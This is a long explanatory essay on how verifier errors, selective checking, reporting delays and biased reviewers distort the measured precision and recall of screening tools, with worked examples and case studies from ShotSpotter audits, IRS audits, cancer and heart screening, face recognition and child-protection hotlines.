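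Edgeworth Analytics considered this problem in its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) and again a year later. The auditors identified the clients that reported the fewest errors for their number of alerts. Removing the lowest 5% or 10% of clients, or assuming that they had reported errors as often as the client at the threshold, lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. This rules out a distortion caused by a few clients that rarely report errors, but it can't detect under-reporting that nearly all clients share. If every client reported only one false alert in twenty, the results would look much the same. A comparison with the clients that report errors most often would have been more informative, and thoroughly checking a random sample of alerts would have been better still.

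New York's contract with SoundThinking requires a score of at least 90%, but false alerts raise the score. The police calculate it by dividing the number of alerts by the sum of alerts, missed shootings and shootings that the company wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in January 2022, there were 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and 2 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 84%. Another 100 alerts that month, all of them false, would have raised the score to 202 ÷ 222, or 91%.

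### Testing the claim that evidence disappears

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the Comptroller that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no shooting. Revolvers don't eject shell casings, casings from a gun fired inside a car may stay in the car, and some shooters pick up their casings. Victims leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and cameras don't cover every street. The company also supplied recordings of alerts that police had left unconfirmed, and says that even an untrained listener can recognise the gunfire in them.

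The recordings are some evidence that the unconfirmed group contains real shootings. We can't use them to estimate how many, because the company selected them. Playing a random sample to independent listeners would help, although a sound that misled the company's reviewer could also mislead the listeners.

The strength of the reply depends on how often police find evidence after a real shooting. For the 95% figure to be right, they would have to find evidence at fewer than one in seven shootings. If they find it at half of all shootings, the 122 confirmed alerts imply 244 shootings and a precision of 26%.

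The police department told the auditors that later events may turn an unconfirmed alert into a confirmed shooting, but its alert records include only the result of the first investigation, so they don't show how often this happens. In its response to the audit, the department said that the overwhelming majority of alerts lead to a complaint report and a follow-up by detectives. If so, at least some of the missing evidence may be in other police files, which the department could match to the alerts.

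The evidence on the first investigations gives the company mixed support. Officers arrived an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds after the alert, enough time for a shooter, a victim or a car to leave, but casings on the pavement would often still be there. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, compared with 20 minutes on each unfounded one. The typical check was therefore more than a quick look from a patrol car, though an average can include many brief visits.

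911 calls allow a rough estimate of precision. Of the 122 confirmed alerts, 89 had a matching call. A 911 call about a shooting is enough to confirm an alert, so if police applied that rule consistently, none of the unconfirmed alerts had one. SoundThinking's letter quotes a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shootings in the city go unreported to 911. The 89 calls would then represent 20% to 25% of the real shootings among all the alerts. That would mean 356 to 445 shootings and a precision of 38% to 47%, which is far above 13% but at most half of 95%.

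The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for unreported shootings. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% go unreported, which would raise the precision to 79%. But the Brookings researchers used ShotSpotter data to count shootings. If some of the alerts in their data were false, they counted shootings that never happened, and their estimate of the unreported share is too high. In the extreme case, an analyst who treated all 940 New York alerts as shootings would find that only 9.5% led to a 911 call. Dividing the 89 calls by 9.5% would then give back the same 940 shootings and a precision of 100%.

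Police could test this better by comparing alerts with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, of which the auditors counted 723 in June 2023. In its response to a similar report from Chicago, SoundThinking says the obstacles to finding evidence are the same however police learn of a shooting. If officers find casings or damage far more often after a 911 call than after an alert in the same neighbourhoods, lost evidence can't fully explain the unconfirmed alerts. The comparison should not count the caller's testimony as evidence, and it would still be imperfect because people may be more likely to report the shootings that leave the most evidence.

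### The denominator in Chicago

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. The city recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated a gun-related crime. The summary mentions the 41,830 outcomes and then gives the rate as 9.1% of police responses, but 9.1% is the share of all 50,176 alerts. The share of alerts with a recorded outcome is 10.9%, which the report also gives later.

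The difference comes from 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. The rate is 9.1% if these alerts are counted as null results and 10.9% if they are left out. If all of them had led to evidence of a gun crime, the rate would be 25.7%, although nothing suggests this happened.

Many of these alerts may be duplicates. The Inspector General found 8,379 records that the city had tagged as duplicates, which is close to the number of alerts without an outcome. It kept the ones that the city had finally classed as ShotSpotter alerts. If the two groups mostly overlap, dispatchers may have recorded an incident's outcome under one alert and left the others blank. In that case, 10.9% would be the better figure for incidents.

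Both percentages measure something slightly different from precision. The Inspector General's list of gun-related crimes includes the unlawful use of a firearm, so officers who answer a false alert and arrest someone nearby for carrying an illegal gun may add to the 4,556. The list also includes all homicides, because the data did not show which ones involved a gun. Another 948 responses led to reports of other crimes. So a check can find a real problem unrelated to the sound that caused the alert.

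SoundThinking objects to using these figures to measure false alerts, arguing in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. A recording can help an investigation, but it can't serve as the check on the alert it produced, because every alert has one and precision would be 100% by definition.

The company is right that the remaining alerts were not all false, but it is hard to tell from Chicago's records which ones were. Police closed 29,480 alerts, 70.5% of those with an outcome, under the code "Other Police Service". Officers could have used that code whether they found spent fireworks or nothing at all.

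## How null results distort precision

When a verifier misses a real problem, a correct flag counts as a null result, which lowers the tool's apparent precision. A verifier can also confirm a problem that isn't there, which raises it. The size of the distortion depends on how often verifiers make each mistake, which flags staff choose to check, how soon staff count the results, and what the verifiers know about the flag.

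### The formula for apparent precision

Write *P* for precision, *s* for verifier sensitivity and *c* for verifier specificity. Among the flagged cases, a share *P* have a real problem, and the verifier confirms a share *s* of those. The other 1 − *P* are sound, and the verifier wrongly confirms a share 1 − *c* of those. Adding the two gives

apparent precision = *P* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *c*)

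In the example, the first term is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096. The second term is zero because the verifier never confirms a problem in a sound case, so apparent precision is 9.6%.

Now suppose verifier specificity is 98% instead of 100%. The verifier still confirms 480 real problems, but also confirms 88 of the 4,400 false flags. Apparent precision is 568 ÷ 5,000, or 11.4%, which is close to the true 12%. But the record as a whole is no better, because 88 of the 568 confirmed results are wrong. A card company would be treating 88 customers' genuine payments as fraud.

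The two errors nearly cancel by coincidence. They would cancel exactly at a specificity of about 97.3%, where 120 wrong confirmations would offset the 120 missed problems. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a software guide for disease surveys, describes the same balance point and notes that a survey understates prevalence at any higher specificity. At a lower specificity the estimate is too high, and at 95% the apparent precision in the example would be 14%.

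The balance also depends on the tool's precision. The next table shows results for the same verifier, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, at the three levels of precision the tool had at different prevalences.

| True precision | Correct confirmations per 1,000 flags | Wrong confirmations per 1,000 flags | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 480.0 | 8.0 | 48.8% |
| 12% | 96.0 | 17.6 | 11.4% |
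| 1.3% | 10.7 | 19.7 | 3.0% |

At the lowest precision, apparent precision is more than double the true figure, and about two-thirds of the confirmed results are wrong. The same verifier therefore makes a precise tool look worse than it is and an imprecise one look better. An organisation that compares two tools by their apparent precision will underestimate the difference between them.

### Correcting for the verifier's errors

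Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. The same adjustment works for precision if the flagged cases take the place of the population and the verification takes the place of the test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving an equation like the one above for the true share. With *A* for apparent precision, the result is

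*P* = (*A* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

When verifier specificity is 100%, this gives 0.096 ÷ 0.8, or 12%. When it is 98%, it gives (0.1136 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, which is also 12%. The formula fails if *s* equals 1 − *c*, because the denominator is then zero. Such a verifier confirms sound cases at the same rate as real problems, so its checks provide no information about precision.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose an analyst has the record with 568 confirmed results but has to guess the verifier's error rates. The table gives the corrected precision for a range of guesses.

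| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity 60% | Assumed sensitivity 80% | Assumed sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.9% | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| 98% | 16.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 11.6% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

None of these guesses is absurd, yet they give estimates from 1.6% to 18.9%. Specificity matters most here because most flagged cases are sound, so a small change in the share of sound cases wrongly confirmed as problems has a large effect on the estimate.

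If the analyst assumed a specificity of 88%, the corrected precision would be negative, because a verifier who wrongly confirmed 12% of sound cases would have confirmed more cases than the record shows. Edwards and colleagues point out that such impossible answers are useful because they rule out some combinations of error rates. In this example, they rule out any specificity below about 88.6%, with a small allowance for chance. Software that replaces a negative answer with zero would hide this warning.

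Measuring the error rates is better than guessing them, but a small test of the verifier leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an organisation verifies *n* flags, measures sensitivity on *m* cases that it knows to have a problem, and measures specificity on *q* cases that it knows to be sound. The variance of the corrected precision is then approximately

[*A*(1 − *A*) ÷ *n* + *P*²*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m* + (1 − *P*)²*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *q*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

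With 5,000 verified flags and a verifier tested on 100 real problems and 100 sound cases, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.5% to 15.5%. Testing the verifier on 1,000 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 1.0 point. Adding more real problems to the test would help much less.

Edwards and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of the 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test tested positive (5.3%). In an earlier validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and one of 32 people without it. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from those 32 people.

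### When the verifier's error rates vary

The verifier's error rates may also differ between kinds of case. Suppose half of the 5,000 flags are on simple cases and half are on complex ones, with 300 real problems in each half. The verifier finds 95% of the problems in simple cases and 65% of those in complex cases, an average of 80%. Apparent precision is then 11.4% for simple cases and 7.8% for complex ones, although true precision is 12% for both.

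Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity gives 14.3% and 9.8%, so the false difference remains. Correcting each figure with its own sensitivity gives 12% for both. If the organisation had tested its verifier only on simple cases, it would assume a sensitivity of 95% throughout and estimate the tool's overall precision at 10.1%.

Changing the tool's threshold can change the verifier's error rates too. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied people who check the matches made by face recognition software, which declares a match when the similarity between two photographs exceeds a threshold. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs. Some pairs showed the same person, and the others showed similar-looking people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched.

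Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at looser thresholds, but 21% of those that still occur at a much stricter one, so verifier specificity fell from 91.5% to 79%. A strict threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people in the remaining ones look more alike. Volunteers recognised 67% of the true matches.

Correcting precision with the wrong specificity can give a less accurate estimate than not correcting it at all. Suppose a security service uses the strict threshold to look for people on a watch list, and 12% of its matches are correct. With reviewers like these volunteers, apparent precision would be about 27%. If the service corrected that figure with the specificity from the looser threshold, it would get 31%, which is even further from the true 12%.

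Trained reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes, and the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range of scores. But the volunteers' error rates varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of comparable accuracy. An organisation that replaces its screening tool may therefore need to retest its verifiers on the new tool's flags, even if the staff and their instructions stay the same.

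### Checking the most suspicious flags first

Organisations often have too few staff to check every flag, so they start with the ones that look most suspicious. Suppose the original verifier in the example, who finds 80% of problems and makes no false confirmations, checks only 2,000 of the 5,000 flags, and these contain 450 of the 600 real problems. The verifier confirms 360 and misses 90. Apparent precision is 18%, well above the tool's true 12%, despite the missed problems.

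The Rogan-Gladen correction raises the estimate from 18% to 22.5%, but that is the true precision of only the 2,000 flags that staff checked. The other 3,000 have a precision of 5%, though the record contains no results for them. From the record alone, the tool's overall precision could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unchecked flags were correct, to 69%, if all of them were.

The number of checks therefore affects apparent precision even when the tool and the verifier stay the same.

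| Flags checked, highest scores first | Real problems among them | Confirmed | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 360 | 288 | 28.8% |
| 2,000 | 450 | 360 | 18.0% |
| 5,000 | 600 | 480 | 9.6% |

If an organisation hires enough investigators to go from 1,000 checks to 5,000, the tool's apparent precision will fall by two-thirds. A manager who doesn't know how staff choose which flags to check could blame the tool for the drop.

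The choice of flags matters more when the top of the ranking separates real problems from false flags well. *PremiseCheck* (2026) gives an example from a tool that looks for factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. In one set of reviews, 4.8% of the comments contained an error. Among the 5% of comments the tool ranked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common, at roughly 10% to 14%.

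For comparison, the researchers asked the language model GPT-5.5 to judge each comment as a whole. The comments it rated most suspicious did not contain many more errors than a random selection, although its AUROC was similar. AUROC is the probability that a ranking places a randomly chosen comment with an error above a randomly chosen comment without one. Two tools can therefore have similar AUROCs but very different precision among the few flags that staff have time to check.

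People may add a second stage of selection. TIGTA describes an IRS model that scores the tax returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Human classifiers then review the model's output without seeing the scores, and make only the high-risk returns available for audit, depending on how many auditors are free. If the classifiers are good at spotting sound returns, the share of audits that find a problem will be higher than the model's precision. But new employees carry out the audits and may miss problems that experienced auditors would find. The no-change rate for these audits therefore depends on the performance of the model, the classifiers and the new employees.

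Whether an analyst can adjust for selection depends on how staff chose which flags to check. Arifin and Yusof distinguish selection that depends on recorded information from selection that depends on the true state of the case or on signs that nobody recorded. If staff check 90% of the high-scoring flags and 10% of the low-scoring ones, an analyst can estimate precision separately for each group and weight each estimate by the number of flags in that group. This method won't work in the example, because staff checked none of the lower 3,000. It can also fail if investigators follow a hunch, since the flags they pick may be worse cases than others with the same score.

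The heart scans that Arifin and Yusof analyse could have this problem. Of the 427 patients who had a positive scan and then the invasive examination, 195 had coronary artery disease, an apparent precision of 46%. If doctors mainly sent the patients who seemed most ill for the examination, and the data don't fully capture how ill they seemed, the scan's precision among all patients with a positive result is lower than 46%.

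### Early results and slow checks

Checks that find nothing often finish first. An auditor can close the audit of a sound return after a few questions, but one who finds an error has to document it, calculate the tax and perhaps argue with the taxpayer. IRS management told TIGTA that no-change audits tend to close more quickly, so the no-change rates for recent tax years may fall as more audits finish. At the end of September 2023, the IRS still had many audits of partnerships and large corporations open for tax years 2018 and 2019.

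Suppose the tool in the example raises its 5,000 flags in January and staff start checking all of them. Staff will eventually have 480 confirmed results and 4,520 null results, but the null results arrive sooner.

| Months since the flags | Null results so far | Confirmed so far | Confirmed, as share of closed checks | Confirmed, as share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,712 | 120 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
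| 6 | 4,068 | 288 | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| 12 | 4,520 | 432 | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| 18 | 4,520 | 480 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

After three months, 96% of the closed checks have found nothing, compared with 90.4% in the end. Dividing confirmed problems by all flags gives a figure that is still affected by the delay but is easier to interpret, because it can only rise as checks finish, unless someone later overturns a confirmed result.

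To compare months fairly, an analyst should follow each month's flags to the same age. For example, the analyst could count confirmed results for the January flags at the end of June and for the July flags at the end of December. If the analyst counted both in December, the January flags would have had almost a year to produce confirmed results and the July flags about six months. The share of closed checks with a confirmed result would be about 8.7% for January and 6.6% for July, so the tool's precision would seem to have fallen by a quarter.

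A flag's age should be counted from when the tool raises it, because a wait before the check begins also delays the result. The comparison assumes that staff work through both months' flags at the same speed. If half the investigators left in August, fewer of the July flags would be confirmed at six months, even if the tool were just as precise. An analyst can detect this by also comparing how many checks are still open at six months.

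Choosing the age involves a compromise, because a short wait gives results while the organisation can still use them but leaves out the problems that take longest to prove. TIGTA reports that the large-business audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average. A count of such audits after six months would give little evidence about the model that chose the returns.

The IRS faces a tighter deadline with a model that recommends which issues to examine on individual returns. For tax year 2021, audits could begin in October 2022, and the IRS last ran the model in February 2023. Only audits that opened and closed within those months could have informed that run, and a high share of them probably ended in no change. If the IRS used such early results to drop unproductive issues, it could drop the ones that take longest to prove.

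Delay can also make a tool look better than it is. A fraud investigator may confirm a stolen card in one phone call but keep other cases open for weeks while trying to reach the cardholder. Early figures would then include too large a share of confirmed cases. Following each month's flags for the same length of time works whether delay makes the tool look better or worse.

### Verifiers who know about the flag

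Verifiers usually know that a tool has flagged the case, and the fraud investigators described earlier can also see its score. This knowledge may lead them to look harder and find problems they would otherwise miss. It may also lead them to interpret harmless details as signs of a problem.

In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, Lalande, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in cervical cancer screening. In this screening, a laboratory first examines cells from the cervix (cytology). If the cells look abnormal, a specialist examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument (colposcopy). The researchers gave 38 specialists photographs from 80 patients. Tissue samples showed moderate precancerous changes or worse in half of these patients. Each specialist judged every case twice, at least six weeks apart, once with the cytology result and once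 without.

| Cytology result | Measure | Specialist not told | Specialist told |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade abnormality | Sensitivity | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| High-grade abnormality | Specificity | 62.1% | 50.5% |
| Benign or borderline | Sensitivity | 59.8% | 36.9% |
| Benign or borderline | Specificity | 63.6% | 81.5% |

When specialists learned of a high-grade result, they confirmed more real disease but also diagnosed disease in more women who didn't have it. A benign result made them miss more disease. In both cases, their judgement moved towards the earlier result, whether or not it was right.

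Suppose verifiers with these error rates checked the flags of a tool with 12% precision. Apparent precision would be 39% if they didn't know about the flags and 53% if they did. The tool would seem much more precise because verifiers who knew about the flags would confirm more results, but only a quarter of the additional confirmed results would be real problems.

The specialists were nevertheless more accurate overall when they knew the cytology result. Sensitivity rose from 51.1% to 63.7% and specificity from 63.5% to 76.6%, because the cytology was right more often than not. Some of the improvement may be artificial, since the researchers acknowledge that cytology had contributed to the final diagnoses. The specialists also worked from still photographs, which made the task harder than a real examination. But if the improvement is real, doctors should know the cytology result when they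 treat a patient, even though evaluating cytology requires checks by people who don't know the result.

Routine screening provides weaker evidence on a much larger scale. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* compares two groups in an English pilot programme. Laboratory staff read cell samples from 403,269 women knowing the result of a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, and samples from another 931,539 women without knowing it. After adjustment, the odds of a referral for abnormal cells were 16% higher when staff knew the HPV result.

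The increase was largest for borderline changes, at 35%, while reports of high-grade changes in women over 50 fell by 19%. This suggests that knowing about a flag influences doubtful cases most. But the study was observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

A clear standard for what counts as a problem may protect verifiers from false flags. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected products using an AI system that marked suspected faults. False marks did not lead them to report more faults that weren't there. The researchers attribute this to the standard, which counted any deviation as a fault and so left no harmless irregularities that a false mark could make look suspicious. Missing marks were more harmful, and in one condition participants overlooked 43.1% of the faults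 that the system had failed to mark.

### Verifiers who expect a false alarm

Frequent false alarms could have the opposite effect, because verifiers who expect to find nothing may check less thoroughly and miss more real problems. If verifier sensitivity in the example fell from 80% to 60%, apparent precision would fall from 9.6% to 7.2%. Finding fewer problems could then lower the verifiers' expectations further.

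*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested how people respond to different shares of false alarms from a computer security system. In the task, described in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), each of 51 participants judged 50 simulated alerts about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for 25 randomly chosen participants, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other 26.

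Average accuracy was almost the same, at 75% in the group with fewer false alarms and 76% in the group with more. A participant who dismissed every alert would have been right 50% of the time in the first group and 86% in the second, so the participants with more false alarms would have scored higher by ignoring everything. They misjudged about 12 alerts each on average, and only seven of their alerts were real, so at least five of those mistakes were false alarms that they took seriously. These results give no sign that they had stopped paying attention, although average accuracy doesn't show how many of the seven real attacks they missed.

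The experiment was probably too short to show what months of false alarms do to an investigator. Half the participants finished all 50 alerts in under 16 minutes, and all participants had been warned in their instructions that many or even all of the alerts might be false. Roden and Layman cite earlier research in which high false alarm rates did reduce people's performance.

In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), Roden, who had worked as a security analyst, suggests that false alarms have a more favourable effect. He believes that analysts become comfortable with frequent false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like and make abnormal activity stand out. This is partly a personal impression, but it means that investigators who start spending less time on each check may be taking less care or may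 have learned to recognise a sound case more quickly.

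## How unchecked cases distort recall

Recall depends on the problems that a tool fails to flag, and most of those are in cases that nobody checks. When someone does check an unflagged case, it is usually for a reason that makes a problem more likely, such as a complaint. The few unflagged cases with a verdict are therefore not representative of the rest.

Suppose customers complain about 500 of the 95,000 unflagged cases in the example, and staff check all 500. These cases contain 100 real problems, and the verifier finds 80 of them.

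| | Confirmed result | Null result | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 4,520 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 420 | 94,500 | 95,000 |

An analyst who looks only at verified cases counts 560 confirmed problems. The tool flagged 480 of them, so its recall appears to be 86%, when it is actually 60%. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the 300 problems among the 94,500 cases with neither a flag nor a complaint. The verifier's misses don't change the estimate, because it overlooks a fifth of the problems in both the flagged and the unflagged cases it checks.

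If staff check every flag and the verifier is equally good on flagged and unflagged cases, this error can only make recall look too high, because each problem that nobody looked for belongs in the denominator but not in the numerator. Specificity looks far too low, because only 420 of the 4,940 null results (8.5%) were unflagged, although the tool leaves 95.6% of all sound cases unflagged. Apparent precision is still 9.6%, because the complaints led to no new checks of flagged cases.

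Medical researchers have often made this mistake without noticing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several reviews of published studies. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals, and a third found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

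Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. The idea is to assume that the unchecked cases in each row of the table resemble the checked ones. Write *F* for the number of flagged cases and *U* for the number of unflagged ones. Let *a* be the share of checked flagged cases with a confirmed result, and *b* the same share for checked unflagged cases. The analyst first multiplies *F* by *a* to estimate the problems among all flagged cases, then multiplies *U* by *b* to estimate those among all unflagged cases. This gives

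recall = *F* × *a* ÷ (*F* × *a* + *U* × *b*)

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example in which the correction works. In it, 1,000 people take a screening test, and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 170 people, 80 of them ill, and negative for 830, 20 of them ill. Doctors check everyone who tested positive but only 83 of those who tested negative, or one in ten, and find that two of the 83 are ill. Among the checked patients, recall is 80 ÷ 82, or 98%. The correction applies the rate of 2 in 83 to all 830 negatives, which gives 20 missed cases and the true recall of 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

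This works because the 83 people are typical of everyone with a negative result. The correction assumes that, among people with the same recorded information, the choice of whom to check doesn't depend on who is ill. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random".

Complaints violate that assumption. In the example, the correction estimates 5,000 × 480 ÷ 5,000 = 480 problem cases among the flagged cases and 95,000 × 80 ÷ 500 = 15,200 among the unflagged ones. Recall is then 480 ÷ 15,680, or about 3%, which is 57 percentage points too low, whereas the uncorrected figure was 26 points too high.

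The correction treats the 500 complaint cases as typical of all unflagged cases, but 20% of the complaint cases have a problem, compared with 0.4% of unflagged cases overall. After allowing for the verifier's misses, it estimates 19,600 problems among the 100,000 cases. An analyst who knew that problems were rare would probably notice the error. If problems were more common or less strongly linked to complaints, the error could easily go unnoticed.

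### Corrected figures for two heart tests

Alonzo also applies the correction to a published study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart under strain, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors examined the arteries of 50 of the 80 patients with a positive test and found coronary artery disease in 43. They examined only 28 of the 407 patients with a negative test and found it in 15. Recall is 74% among the examined patients and 24% after the correction.

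The drop to 24% depends on those 28 patients being typical of everyone who tested negative. If they were, more than half of that group had the disease. But doctors presumably had some reason, such as worrying symptoms, to order an invasive examination despite a negative test. If so, 24% is too low, for the same reason as the 3% in the example.

From the study's data alone, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. It would be 10% if every unexamined patient with a negative test was ill and every unexamined patient with a positive test was healthy, and 83% in the opposite case. Alonzo describes how to plot all the combinations of recall and specificity that the data allow. The uncorrected recall of 74% and specificity of 65% are not a possible combination, so at least one of them must be wrong.

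In the heart-scan data that Arifin and Yusof analyse, estimated recall depends heavily on the assumption chosen. It is 97.5% among the examined patients, 81.9% with the Begg-Greenes correction, and 71.2% with a model that allows which patients were examined to depend on whether they were ill.

The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate. The model's estimates imply that about 74% of the unexamined patients with a positive scan had the disease, compared with 46% of the examined ones. Among patients with a negative scan, the shares are 30% and 11%. If doctors tended to examine the patients who seemed most ill, the examined patients would be expected to have the higher shares. Doctors may instead have had another reason, such as sparing frail patients an invasive procedure, but the data can't confirm this because the unexamined patients' disease status was never verified.

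### Corrections based on a handful of misses

Even when its assumption holds, the correction can be very imprecise, because it multiplies the often tiny number of problems found among unflagged cases by a large factor.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Doctors take tissue samples from 75 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan and confirm cancer in 50. They also take samples from 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find five cancers. Correcting for the unchecked patients lowers recall from 91% to 57%. If doctors had found two cancers instead of five in the patients with normal scans, the corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none.

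A published study of a self-collected test for human papillomavirus had this weakness. It reported a corrected recall of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers noticed that the researchers had checked only a few of the women who tested negative and had found no missed cases among them. One missed case would have lowered the corrected recall to 70%. In a much larger study of heart scans, which found 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the corrected recall by only about three percentage points.

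Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies in which doctors checked 10% of 5,000 participants. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. These estimates are about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 participants that checks everyone.

In the running example, 500 unflagged cases chosen at random would contain about two problems. The corrected recall would be 72% if the verifier confirmed one problem and 46% if it confirmed three. Removing the bias therefore doesn't help much unless the organisation also checks enough unflagged cases.

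### Recording the complaints

An analyst can relax the assumption by recording more about each case. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* adds imaging and clinical information to the correction for breast cancer tests. Disease may then influence who gets checked, but only through the test result and the recorded information.

In the example, the analyst can split the unflagged cases into those with a complaint and those without, to avoid applying the 20% problem rate among the complaint cases to the other 94,500. The split would also help if staff couldn't check every complaint. If they checked only the first 250 and confirmed 40 problems, the analyst could estimate that the full 500 contained 80, provided early and late complaints were alike.

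But the correction now requires a separate problem rate for cases with neither a flag nor a complaint. Staff have checked none of those cases, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and the analyst can only try different assumptions about that rate. In the next table, we assume the analyst knows the verifier's sensitivity and has used it to calculate that there are 600 problems among the flagged cases and 100 among the complaint cases.

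| Assumed share of the 94,500 cases with a problem | Problems among them | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 75% |
| 0.32% (the true share) | 300 | 60% |
| 1% | 945 | 36% |
| 20% (as among complaint cases) | 18,900 | 3% |

The uncorrected 86% is therefore based on the assumption that customers complained about every problem the tool missed, and the corrected 3% on the assumption that complaints are unrelated to problems. Both assumptions are extreme, and any figure between 3% and 86% fits the record equally well.

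Alonzo describes another approach, by the statistician Xiao-Hua Zhou, that uses the ratio between the chance of checking an unflagged case with a problem and the chance of checking an unflagged sound one. In the example, staff checked 25% of the unflagged cases with a problem but only 0.42% of the unflagged sound ones, a ratio of about 59. An analyst who knew that ratio would get the right recall, but guessing 10 would give 21% and guessing 100 would give 72%. In practice nobody knows the ratio, because calculating it requires knowing how many unchecked cases have a problem.

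Complaints are only one of the signals an analyst can record. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to studies in which any of three screening tests can lead to a check. A second tool can likewise reveal problems the first missed.

In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), investigators reviewed 1,925 alerts from an existing set of rules and confirmed 71 (3.7%), then reviewed 173 alerts from a new model and confirmed 23 (13.3%). The rules' queue of high-priority alerts had missed 19 of those 23, which its own record could not show. Because investigators had reviewed very different proportions of alerts in the two queues, the researchers compared the tools by precision and number of alerts instead of recall. This was sensible, since the alerts contain no information about abuse that both tools missed. Only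 checking cases that neither tool flagged, ideally a random sample, can show how many problems they contain.

### Selective labels and child protection

Machine learning researchers had the same difficulty when comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named it the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A court can see whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. If judges detain people for reasons that aren't in the data, the released defendants differ from the detained ones in ways an analyst can't adjust for.

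*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that together allow a single estimate instead of a range. The recorded information must account for any link between selection and outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected. The complaint checks can't satisfy both. The first assumption fails if the organisation doesn't record complaints, and the second fails if it does, because cases with neither a flag nor a complaint have no chance of being checked.

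The second assumption also fails in child protection, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). The paper studies a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. Its data cover 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. The goal was to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years, but this outcome was known only for reports that call workers had chosen to investigate. If every call worker would dismiss a certain kind of report, the data contain no outcomes for it.

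De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the call workers' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. They trained a model to predict whether a worker would investigate a report. If the predicted chance was below 5%, they added the report to the training data as one that would not lead to a placement. They could then correct for the remaining selection by giving more weight to investigated reports of a kind that workers seldom investigate.

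On the real data, this made little difference to overall performance, partly because few reports so clearly warranted dismissal. The researchers then altered the data so that every report except those most likely to be investigated counted as dismissed and harmless. A model trained only on investigated reports now gave misleading scores to many of the dismissed ones. This fault appeared only when the researchers tested the model on dismissed reports as well as investigated ones.

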